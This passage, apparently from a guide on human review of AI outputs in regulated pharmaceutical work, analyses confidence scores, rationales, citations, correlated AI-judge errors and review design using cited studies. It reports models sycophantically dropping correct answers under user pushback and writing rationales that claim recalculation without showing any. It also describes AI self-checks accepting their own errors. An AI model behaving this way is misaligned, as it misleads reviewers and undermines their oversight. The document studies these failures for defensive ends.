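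How useful a confidence score is also depends on the task. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026; not the Sánchez who wrote the review on diagnosis) had models read values from pictures of charts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated about 98% confidence on average, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.3%. Sánchez also had models answer questions by searching a folder of financial documents, which is closer to assembling a deviation report. GPT-5.6 Sol got 82.9% of the questions right when the folder held only the relevant files, and 78.9% when it held other files too. Sánchez reports that the models' confidence in this task was the same whether they were right or wrong. The test had only 41 invented questions, and an audit found that some of its conclusions depended on the grading method.

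*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a task that resembles review, judging whether a text is faithful to its source. In models released after 2025, verdicts agreed better with stated confidence than in earlier models, but a verdict that agrees with the stated confidence can still be wrong.

Without a score, people have to infer the model's confidence from its wording, and they do it badly. Steyvers and colleagues showed participants a model's answer with its usual explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The participants' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with AUCs of about 0.59 to 0.60, well below those of the models' own probabilities. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right from wrong answers.

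Opening phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence in the model's answers. When Steyvers and colleagues simulated answers whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people estimated more accurately whether those answers were correct, but their own answers to the exam questions didn't become more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. A warning is therefore useful only if the reviewer has some way of finding the right answer.

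### Feature attribution and written rationales

Feature attribution estimates how much each part of the input contributed to a classifier's output. One common method, SHAP, averages the change in output from adding a feature over every order in which the features could be added. Suppose a classifier gives a deviation a 20% chance of being major with no words as input, 50% with only "sterile", 30% with only "leak", and 80% with both. Adding "sterile" first raises the chance by 30 points, and adding it second raises it by 50, so its SHAP value is 40 points. The value for "leak" is the average of 10 and 30, or 20 points. The two values add up to the 60-point rise from 20% to 80%.

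LIME, another common method, creates many variants of the report with words removed and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a weighted sum that approximates the classifier's output for reports close to this one, and the words with the largest weights become the highlights.

Both methods show what moved the classifier, which is useful for discovering that it recognises trays instead of cracks. They don't show whether the output is right, because a classifier may give the most weight to "sterile" both when it rates a deviation correctly and when it doesn't. Highlighting is also poor at showing the effect of missing words, such as "sterile", which was absent from the packaging deviations that the classifier underrated.

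Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people decide when to follow an AI. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering law-school admission questions. They chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence score. Others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was either LIME highlights or phrases chosen by an expert, and for the law-school questions it was a short written argument.

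For the beer reviews, people reached 82% accuracy alone, 89% with the AI's answer and score, and 88% when they also saw highlights for the answer. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and, for beer reviews and law-school questions, less accurate when it was wrong. They did not have this second effect for book reviews, possibly because most of the AI's mistakes there were obvious to people.

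Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people the case for the alternative answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often on those items, but their final accuracy didn't improve significantly. Participants learned after every item whether they had been right. GxP reviewers seldom get that feedback, so explanations could mislead them for longer.

An LLM's written rationale may not describe the calculation that produced its answer. Huang and Zhang (2026) give an example in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. Claude Haiku 4.5 had worked through 54 rounds of an arithmetic task and reached a value on the correct side of a threshold. When a user disagreed, the model wrote that it was recalculating, showed no calculation, and gave a new, wrong value. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) finds that written reasoning makes models less likely to follow a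 user's wrong suggestion, but can hide the cases in which they do.

Written steps can also make an error harder to correct. Huang and Zhang gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a wrong answer, presented as its own earlier answer. In some trials, they included a step-by-step derivation with one corrupted step. Questioning by a user then had an effect 29 to 41 percentage points smaller than when the model had only the wrong value. In further tests, this protective effect depended on the model and the wording.

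These experiments compare texts, so they can't show what happened inside the model. That may not matter much to a reviewer. If a rationale lists 02:10 as the time the line stopped and 03:02 as the time it restarted, she can compare both times with the machine's log and calculate the duration herself. But she has nothing to check if the rationale only describes the duration as "carefully verified against the available records".

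### Citations

A draft report might state that air monitoring stayed within limits one night and cite the site's monitoring procedure. The procedure exists, is current and covers air monitoring, but it shows only that someone should have taken measurements. To support the claim, the report would have to cite that night's results.

A cited source can therefore exist without supporting the claim. Software can often confirm that the source exists by looking up its document number, but someone has to read the passage to check that it supports the claim. For a GxP record, they should read the version that was in force on the day. Sánchez argues for "receipts", which trace each statement to its evidence, because an agent can combine accurate figures with an invented explanation. A list of sources at the end of a report doesn't show which sentences lack support. Even complete receipts won't reveal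 an omission, such as the opened barrier.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested sources and explanations separately. Each of 308 participants answered eight factual questions with the help of an LLM, which gave wrong answers to half of them. Most people in a pilot had got these questions wrong. The table shows how often participants agreed with the LLM, and the measures d' and c from the section on appropriate reliance, calculated here from the group averages.

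| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | d' | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

Explanations mainly made people more willing to accept any answer (higher c). Sources helped them tell right answers from wrong ones (higher d'), although people still did barely better than chance.

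The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so participants who opened one shown with a wrong answer could often find the contradiction. But participants clicked on a source in only about a quarter of the cases where sources were shown, and 189 of the 308 never clicked. When the LLM was wrong, those who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so part of the difference may be because more careful people clicked more often. Clicking alone wasn't enough, since most who clicked still gave the wrong answer.

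Contradictions within an answer were another useful clue. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the answer was "yes" to whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations given work out at about half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory wrong answers and 83.3% of the consistent ones. None of the 12 explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so finding one was a good reason to reject the answer. But nine of the 21 answers without a contradiction were also wrong, so its absence was weak evidence that an answer was right.

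### Asking again and pushing back

A reviewer who doubts an answer can ask the tool again. A deterministic classifier will return the same answer for the same input, so repeating the request adds no information. An LLM may give a different answer, but it will still lack anything missing from the input, such as a maintenance log that an engineer forgot to attach.

Suppose a tool is wrong in 10% of cases, and a second run repeats 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The chance that the first answer is wrong falls only from 10% to 8.6% if the two answers agree, but rises to 31% if they differ. With these invented figures, a reviewer has good reason to check the records when the answers differ, and little reason to skip that check when they agree.

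Asking again in the same conversation is weaker still, because the model's first answer is part of the text it works from. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found that models stick to an initial answer more than the evidence warrants but give too much weight to advice that contradicts it. A second tool can give a more independent opinion, provided nobody shows it the first tool's reasoning. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested several kinds of misleading hint and found that wrong justifications taken from another model's real answers did the most damage.

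Challenging the tool can trigger sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user against the evidence. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which asking "Are you sure?" led chat models to drop between 10% and 80% of their correct answers, depending on the model and the wording. Pushback can also lead a model to correct an error, so its value depends on how often each happens.

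Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a formula for this. Let a be the tool's accuracy before the challenge, c the share of wrong answers it corrects, and k the share of right answers it abandons. (This c is a simple rate, not the criterion in the table above.) The challenge changes accuracy by

(1 − a) × c − a × k

so it helps only if a is below c / (c + k). When Lee told the small open model Qwen3-4B that its answer didn't seem right and asked if it was sure, the model corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones. The break-even accuracy is therefore 76%. The model had started at 66%, so the challenge improved its accuracy, by 5.7 points.

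A tool good enough for GxP work would probably start with much higher accuracy. Suppose one sorts 1,000 deviations into minor and major with 95% accuracy and responds to challenges at the same rates.

| Original output | Keeps its answer | Reverses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 950 right | 821 | 129 |
| 50 wrong | 28 | 22 |

Of the 151 reversals, 129 replace a right answer with a wrong one. A reviewer who took each reversal as a sign that the first answer was wrong would be mistaken 85% of the time, and accepting the new answers would lower accuracy from 95% to about 84%. If the tool keeps its answer, the chance of an error falls only from 5% to 3.3%.

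The rates at which models abandon right answers and correct wrong ones under pushback vary widely. Two small models in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) abandoned about 42% and 43% of their right answers and corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), the ratio of the first rate to the second fell as models grew larger, and the two were equal at seven to eight billion parameters. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found that DeepSeek with its reasoning mode off switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in about 12% of cases when users stated a false belief. Lee found that the length allowed for a reply also matters. Qwen3-4B corrected only 12.3% of its errors when limited to 96 tokens, so a reviewer who demands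 a one-line answer may prevent a useful correction.

Huang and Zhang tested newer commercial models and found that a model that rarely changes its verdict under one kind of pressure can still change it often under another. On moral questions, which have no agreed right answer, GPT-5 mini's rate of changed verdicts rose by 38.1 points when a user stated the opposite opinion, but by only 4.7 when the user challenged it mildly without giving an opinion. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the increases were 2.9 and 15.2 points. Claude Opus 5 showed no increase when users stated the opposite opinion. Most models changed their verdicts far more often on questions where their answers had already varied without any pressure. Challenging the tool may therefore be least informative on borderline deviations, where a reviewer would most like a second opinion.

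On the arithmetic task, which had right answers, Sonnet 4.6 usually wrote out the calculation again under most of the challenges that Huang and Zhang tried, and about 85% to 94% of those replies ended with the correct answer. Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work, and when users stated the opposite view, it was more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one.

How the reviewer phrases her doubt also affects the reply. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), more aggressive challenges make a model more likely to give in. In an example from *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), a single suggestion from the patient led Gemma-3-27B to replace a correct diagnosis with a syndrome the researchers had made up. If a case processor asks "Isn't this really non-serious?", the tool's agreement may reflect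 her question more than the doctor's letter.

In a small preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT's help and then question it further. The extra conversation changed their answers in only 3 of 47 cases, but it raised their confidence in 19 and lowered it in 8. Some people said they felt more confident because ChatGPT had repeated itself. In 11 cases, someone answered correctly although ChatGPT was wrong, and in 7 of those the person had checked a source.

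The deviation report's reviewer needs the source record to check a figure, because questioning the tool can't confirm it. If the draft puts the stoppage at 22 minutes, the tool may repeat that figure with a justification, change it to 30 with an apology, or happen to give the correct figure, 52. She can't tell which reply is right without the machine's log, which is enough to settle the figure. Asking "Which entry did you take the start time from?" can still save her time by leading her to the right page.

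### What each signal is worth

| Signal | Sensible use | Local test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier score | Deciding which outputs to check first | Compare scores with verified answers for each site, product and category |
| Token probability | The same, for short answers from a fixed list | As above, repeated after every model change |
| Stated confidence | A reason to check when low, but no reason to skip a check when high | Count the errors among outputs with the highest confidence |
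| Feature attribution | Discovering that a tool relies on the wrong features | Measure reviewers' detection and false-rejection rates with and without it |
| Written rationale | A list of claims to check | As for feature attribution |
| Citation | Finding the relevant passage quickly | Sample citations and count how many exist, are current and support the claim |
| Repeated answer | A reason to check if the answers differ | Run known right and wrong cases twice in separate sessions |
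| Reversal under challenge | A reason to open the record, but no grounds for changing it | Challenge known right and wrong outputs in the same words and count reversals of both |

The known answers for these tests have to come from the source records or from experts who haven't seen the tool's output. Past approvals aren't suitable, because any of the tool's errors that reviewers had accepted would count as right answers and make its scores look better than they are.

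Small samples also limit what a site can learn. If a packaging site checks 100 outputs with a score of 90% and finds 90 right, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. That rules out the 70% in the earlier example, but to tell 90% from 87%, the site would need well over a thousand verified outputs. The supplier might replace the model before the site had collected that many.

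## How many errors a review catches

However good a tool's signals are, a reviewer will miss some errors. Suppose a tool rates 1,000 deviations and 5% of the ratings, or 50, are wrong. A reviewer who detects 70% of the errors finds 35 and lets 15 through:

errors left = outputs × share wrong × (1 − detection rate) = 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 15

This assumes she corrects each wrong rating she finds. The company also has to measure the 70%, for instance by planting errors, because signed records don't show it.

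If a second reviewer detects 70% of the 15 errors the first reviewer missed, including those the first found too hard, 4.5 remain. In this case, the two reviewers are independent. If the second reviewer detects only 30% of the 15, 10.5 remain. Either second reviewer could score 70% in a test on fresh outputs, so a company can't tell from individual scores how much the second review adds.

### Why two reviewers miss the same errors

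Reviewers who work separately can still miss the same errors if they all get the same documents. Suppose 40 of the 50 errors are visible in those documents, and each reviewer catches 35 of the 40 on average. No reviewer catches the other ten, because finding them requires information outside the documents, such as a repair recorded in a maintenance log that nobody attached. Each reviewer's average detection rate is then 35 out of 50, or 70%.

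| | Visible errors left | Hidden errors left | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before review | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| After one reviewer | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| After two | 0.6 | 10 | 10.6 |
| After three | 0.1 | 10 | 10.1 |

The third signature removes about half an error. Three independent reviewers would have left 1.35.

Two reviewers can miss the same error for reasons other than a missing attachment. If both start from an AI draft that puts the stoppage at 22 minutes, the draft biases both toward that figure. If both took the same training course, neither may know about a rule that the course left out. If everyone on site assumes that packaging deviations are harmless, both reviewers can approve an unjustified low rating.

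The second reviewer also encounters fewer errors, 15 in 1,000 instead of 50, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. He may also check less if he sees that a colleague has already signed.

A second reviewer can catch more of the remaining errors by reading different material than by rereading the same documents. Suppose he reads only the maintenance log and finds seven of the ten hidden errors but none of the visible ones. He would score 14% in a test on all 50 errors, but after both reviews only 8 errors would remain. If the second reviewer were instead a colleague who scores 70% using the same documents as the first reviewer, 10.6 would remain.

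### When a review adds errors

The examples so far assume that the reviewer never changes a correct output to a wrong one. Suppose a better tool gets only 1% of its 1,000 ratings wrong, and the reviewer corrects 5 of those 10 errors. If she also wrongly changes 1% of the 990 correct ratings, she adds about 10 errors, and the record ends up with about 15 instead of the original 10.

This calculation assumes that every wrong change stays in the record. If the engineer who investigated the deviations objected to six of the ten wrong changes and got them reversed, the record would have 9 errors, a slight improvement.

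With p as the tool's error rate, H as the detection rate and F as the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils, a review lowers the number of errors only if

p × H > (1 − p) × F

This reviewer improves the record only if the tool is wrong more than about 2% of the time. If a software update makes the tool more accurate, the same reviewer can therefore start to make the record worse.

Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Most safety departments would accept ten non-serious cases wrongly marked as serious in exchange for finding five serious cases that had been marked non-serious. The ten errors create some hurried paperwork, but the five corrections could lead to an earlier warning to doctors.

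A second reviewer has less room for mistakes because fewer errors are left for him to find. In the example with 15 remaining errors, a second reviewer who finds 4.5 of them reduces the total number of errors only if he introduces errors into fewer than about one in 220 of the 985 correct outputs.

### Whether a person and an AI beat either alone

People often justify human review on the grounds that a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this idea on 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

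People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). The second comparison is likely to be somewhat biased against the combination, because chance tends to inflate the better of two measured scores, especially in a small experiment. Still, the average result does not support the idea that the combination beats both.

The average hides a large difference between tasks. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Two tasks from the same laboratory show the pattern, with the same design and an equally accurate AI:

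| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. That fits the arithmetic above, because someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one is about as likely to overrule the AI when it is right as when it is wrong.

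In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing text or making an image, they seemed to do better (g = 0.19), but this gain could be due to chance, and only 34 of the 370 results came from such tasks. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

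Rating a deviation as minor or major is a decision task, and drafting the report is a creation task. Drafting therefore seems the better use of a person and an AI together, though a draft can score well for writing and still contain false statements. For example, an invented air-monitoring result might not lower its quality score.

The experiments in the 2024 analysis mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers as of 26 October 2026. The pattern is much the same. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35), though only 171 results allowed the second comparison.

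Results were better when the person and the AI did different parts of the work. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that divided the work in advance, too few to conclude anything. The newer finding is a correlation, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. In the newer analysis, AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

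A company that must have a person review AI output can't use the AI alone, even if the AI would do better without review. But it can find out whether its reviewers improve on the tool by counting the errors before and after review. Neither meta-analysis provides this comparison for GxP work. If the reviewers make a good classifier's results worse, the company could have them look for errors the classifier can't detect, such as missing records, instead of rating every deviation again.

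### A second AI as checker

A second AI costs less than a second person and can read every output, but it only helps if it is right on the outputs that the first tool gets wrong.

Asking a model to check its own work is the weakest form of review. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six fairly small models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers in a fresh session. The models accepted 71% of their wrong answers. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than another model's, even when the source was hidden. When a model answered the question again without seeing its first answer, it repeated the error or gave a compatible one 79% of the time.

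Jin and colleagues got better results with a narrower check. They had the model identify a visible detail that would distinguish an answer from an alternative, rather than asking whether the answer was right. A fresh session then reported that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also overturned 12.1% of the right ones. At those rates, the check would find three or four of the 15 errors left after the first review and wrongly challenge about 119 of the 985 correct outputs. A reviewer could use it to decide where to look, but letting it change records automatically would be dangerous.

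Models from different companies can still make many of the same errors. *FinGREAT* (Mehra, Routledge and colleagues, 2026) tested 44 models on a task rather like classifying deviations. The models had to identify which of 11 accounting relationships each of 483 passages from company filings described. The two most accurate, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each got 35 passages wrong, including 27 that both got wrong. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared only two or three.

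If a company used one of these models to check the other by comparing labels, it would be sure to see a disagreement on only 8 of the 35 errors. Both models were wrong on the rest, so their labels would differ only where they had picked different wrong ones. Some of these shared errors may come from ambiguous passages, since the accounting experts who set the right answers didn't always agree. GxP records contain ambiguous passages too, so that explanation is only partly reassuring.

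*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a similar overlap when GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. When one model was wrong, a given other model was therefore also wrong about 60% of the time. The two reviewers who leave 10.5 errors in the worked example have almost the same correlation, 0.57.

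A standard formula converts the average correlation ρ among n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For the three models, the formula gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 effective votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to nine models from seven developers that judged whether one sentence follows from another, and got 2.2. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those unanimous answers were wrong. People disagree on many of the items, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. But a company that skipped human review whenever several models agreed would be relying on much less evidence than the number of votes suggests.

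Human judgements overlap too, although apparently less than the models' do. By the same measure, Kohli puts human annotators at 4.0 to 5.8 across three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Neither comparison involved colleagues from one department who had trained together, and such colleagues' errors may well overlap more.

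Having several models vote on an answer doesn't reliably remove errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote can't identify the right answer when most of the other models make the same mistake. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* that panels of three models did no better on radiology questions than their best member. All three models chose the same wrong option about 6% of the time.

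More capable models aren't necessarily better at catching each other's errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones tended to share more of their errors. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance.

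Shared errors can also make a tool look more accurate than it is. If the tool makes 50 errors and the second AI that grades it makes 30 of the same ones, the company will count only 20 of the 50 and may decide that the tool needs less review.

Adding weaker models can make a panel's judgments more independent but less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five smaller open ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But the combined panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three models from different providers alone.

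These studies mostly asked for one answer from a fixed list. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) is closer to document review. AI reviewers looked for five planted errors in each of 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. In one round, a fresh session of Opus 4.6 found 56 of the 150 errors, and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, whereas two Opus 4.6 reviews together found 64.

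GPT-5.4 therefore found 29 (31%) of the 94 errors that the first reviewer had missed, compared with 43% of all 150 errors. The second model was useful, but less so than its overall detection rate would suggest, and both reviewers missed the remaining 65 errors.

All the reviewers did badly on missing content. In the four setups for which Song reports results by error type, they found 14% to 21% of missing functions, compared with 35% to 58% of factual errors. If a company gives an AI only a general request to review a document, the AI will probably miss most of what the drafting tool left out.

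The figures are rough. The study is a single-author preprint, and software decided whether a reviewer's comment matched a planted error, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. The original model's three rounds found 56, 37 and 29 errors, so the results depend heavily on which round one uses. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so part of the pair's advantage may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer.

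### Fixed rules

A fixed rule is a check that someone writes in advance and software applies the same way each time. For the filling line, a rule could subtract the stop time in the machine's log from the restart time and block any report that gives a different duration. Other rules could reject a result without a unit, or hold a safety case labelled "non-serious" if the hospital admission field contains a date.

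A fixed rule can catch an error that several language models share. In an example from *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models all gave the energy of a reaction as 1,900 kilojoules per mole, when the expected answer was 11.44 kilojoules per gram. They followed the same convention, so comparing their answers would never have exposed the error. A rule that compares the unit in the answer with the required unit would flag it every time.

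Suppose 6 of the 15 errors the first reviewer missed concern durations, units or blank fields. Rules that check for these could catch all 6 and leave 9, fewer than the 10.5 left by the second reviewer. The rules would also keep working on the ten-thousandth output, when errors have become too rare to hold a person's attention.

Rules catch only the problems their author thought of. A rule that searches a doctor's letter for the word "hospital" misses "two nights on the ward" and wrongly stops a case that says "no hospital stay". No simple rule can decide whether worn equipment or a careless operator caused a jam. A second AI can try to, and it may also notice a problem that nobody expected.

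A rule must also check the AI draft against the right source. If the operator entered the wrong stop time in the batch record, a rule that compares the draft with that record will pass the wrong duration. Because rules take little effort to run, a company could test each one on several years of past records and count the known errors it catches and the correct outputs it blocks.

### Errors that only a trend exposes

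Reviewers miss some errors because each output looks plausible on its own. In a case Bhandari described in Pharmaceutical Online, a tool trained on data from a sterile site underrated a packaging site's deviations. The quality team approved each rating, and the error emerged only when several months of ratings were compared between sites.

One consultant's account shows how a review can miss such an error, but not how often that happens. Requiring more signatures would probably not have helped, because another reviewer would have seen the same plausible ratings one at a time.

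A simple calculation shows how quickly a trend could raise the alarm. Suppose 8% of a site's deviations are normally high-risk. The chance that any one deviation is not high-risk is 0.92, so the chance of 60 in a row without a single high-risk one is

0.92⁶⁰ ≈ 0.0067

or about 0.7%. No single rating among the 60 needs to look odd, but together they give the company a strong reason to investigate. If only 2% were normally high-risk, the same run would have a probability of about 30%, and the company would need 228 deviations in a row to get below 1%.

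The 8% has to be right for the site. A packaging site may have fewer high-risk deviations than a site that fills vials, so its own history from before the tool is a better guide than the company average. The formula also treats deviations as unrelated, although one worn part can cause five in a week. A company that watches 20 sites has about a 13% chance of seeing such a run at one of them even if the tool works perfectly. A run without high-risk ratings is therefore a reason to have someone rate a sample again without seeing the tool's answers.

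A partial fault is harder to detect. If the tool underrates half of the high-risk deviations, a batch of 60 will have two or three high-risk ratings instead of about five, but even a tool that works properly will give two or fewer about 13% of the time. With 300 deviations, a drop from 24 high-risk ratings to 12 would be hard to explain by chance. Random errors, such as one report that leaves out the opened barrier, won't show up in a trend of risk ratings.

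Detecting a trend also takes time. At 20 deviations a month, the site would need three months to collect 60. By then, about five high-risk deviations would have gone through with too low a rating, and the company would have to find and reopen them.

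## How to design the review step

In the case-intake pilot from the CIOMS report, people corrected an average of 2.4 of about 69 data points per case. If they found 90% of the errors, about one case in four still contained an error after the review. If they found 70%, an average of about one error per case remained. The harm depends on which data points are wrong. A wrong postcode for the doctor who sent the report does little harm, but a missed hospital stay can delay a warning.

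Reviewers will miss some errors, but a company can design the review so that most of those errors are harmless. It has to choose which outputs people see and in what order they work, and give them the right material, enough time and a useful record to fill in. Each choice has drawbacks, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### Which outputs a person sees

Reviewing every output is the easiest policy to defend, and sometimes the rules require it. It is also the most expensive, and reviewers find a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. The alternatives are to review only the outputs with the highest risk, those with the lowest confidence scores, or a random sample.

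FDA rates risk with a two-scale matrix, which CIOMS reproduces. One scale is how much the model's output counts compared with the other evidence for a decision, and the other is how much harm a wrong decision would do. A tool's seriousness label ranks high on both if it alone determines how fast a case moves, while the patient's initials rank low on harm.

Selecting outputs for review by risk can go badly wrong if the risk rating comes from the tool. Suppose a safety department reviews every case that the tool labels serious and lets the others through. Its reviewers will correct the cases wrongly labelled serious, which mostly saves paperwork, but will never see the serious cases labelled non-serious. The company has to define risk by something that doesn't depend on the tool's output, such as a new substance or a report from a clinical trial, both of which CIOMS gives as examples of high-risk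 contexts.

A company needs verified local cases to set a confidence threshold, because it has to know how often the tool is wrong at each score. Suppose a tool extracts the date of the first dose from 1,000 cases a week. Each check costs €4, and checking finds 80% of the errors.

| Tool's confidence | Cases | Wrong dates | Cost of checking all | Errors found | Cost per error found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
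| Below 70% | 50 | 15 | €200 | 12 | €17 |
| 70–90% | 150 | 15 | €600 | 12 | €50 |
| 90–98% | 300 | 6 | €1,200 | 4.8 | €250 |
| Above 98% | 500 | 2 | €2,000 | 1.6 | €1,250 |

If a wrong date causes €100 of extra work on average, the company should check the cases below 90%. Reviewers see 200 cases, and 14 of the 38 errors remain. If physicians also use the date to judge whether the medicine caused the event, a wrong date might cost €500. The threshold then rises to 98%, reviewers see 500 cases, and about 9 errors remain.

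The table is valid only while the tool keeps making the same errors. Suppose a hospital group changes its letter template and puts the printing date where the date of the first dose used to be. The tool extracts the printing date with 99% confidence, so errors above 98% confidence rise from 2 to 25 a week, and reviewers who see only low-confidence cases miss all of them.

Reviewing a random sample of 50 high-confidence cases costs €200 a week. In a normal week, reviewers would have about a 1% chance of finding two or more errors in the sample. After the template change, the chance would be about 60% in any one week and 84% within two weeks. Two errors in one week's sample would therefore be a sensible trigger for checking all the high-confidence cases.

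The sampled cases should go into the same queue as the low-confidence ones, with the scores hidden. If reviewers know that a case has a high confidence score, they may check it less carefully, and the tool will seem better than it is. CIOMS also advises that, after a change to the tool, people should first check samples that the change affects, such as handwritten letters after an update to how the tool handles them.

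### Judging before or after the AI

People who see an AI's answer first tend to shift their own judgement towards it, as the pathology experts did with tumour percentages. Asking them to make their own judgement first should prevent this, but the benefit can disappear as soon as they see the AI's answer.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain used witness statements to judge the guilt of defendants in three criminal cases. They also saw an assessment, supposedly from an AI, that was right in the first two cases and contradicted the statements in the third. One group judged each case before seeing the AI's assessment, then confirmed or modified that assessment. The other group confirmed or modified the assessment first, then made their own judgment.

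When the AI was wrong, 66.2% of people who judged before seeing its assessment gave the right verdict, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first. After the first group saw the assessment, only 43.2% of them were right. The other group's figure at the same step was 34.2%, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

Only 25 of the 150 people adopted the AI's wrong answer. Another 67 chose a "medium" probability of guilt, so they rejected the AI's answer without replacing it with the right one. A review form with a vague middle option could lead reviewers to do the same. If a processor can mark a case as "unclear", the case must then go to someone who will settle it.

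A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases gave much the same result, even though Agudo and colleagues had removed the ambiguous statements. In three of the cases, the witnesses cleared the defendant but the AI did not. People who judged these cases before seeing the AI's assessment gave an average guilt rating of 18 out of 100, compared with 28 for people who saw the assessment first. Once both groups had seen it, 31.3% of those who had judged first and 29.5% of the others got all three cases right.

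The participants in the experiments above were laypeople, but Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the image, and eight saw them only after recording their own findings. The first group reported 71% of the findings that the AI had flagged, and the second reported 65%.

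On the findings with the most reliable reference answers, the radiologists who judged first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less often when the AI was right (94% against 96%). With so few participants, these differences could easily be due to chance.

The radiologists who judged first hardly used the AI. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgements, although the AI alone was 94% accurate, compared with 90% for their group and 91% for the other.

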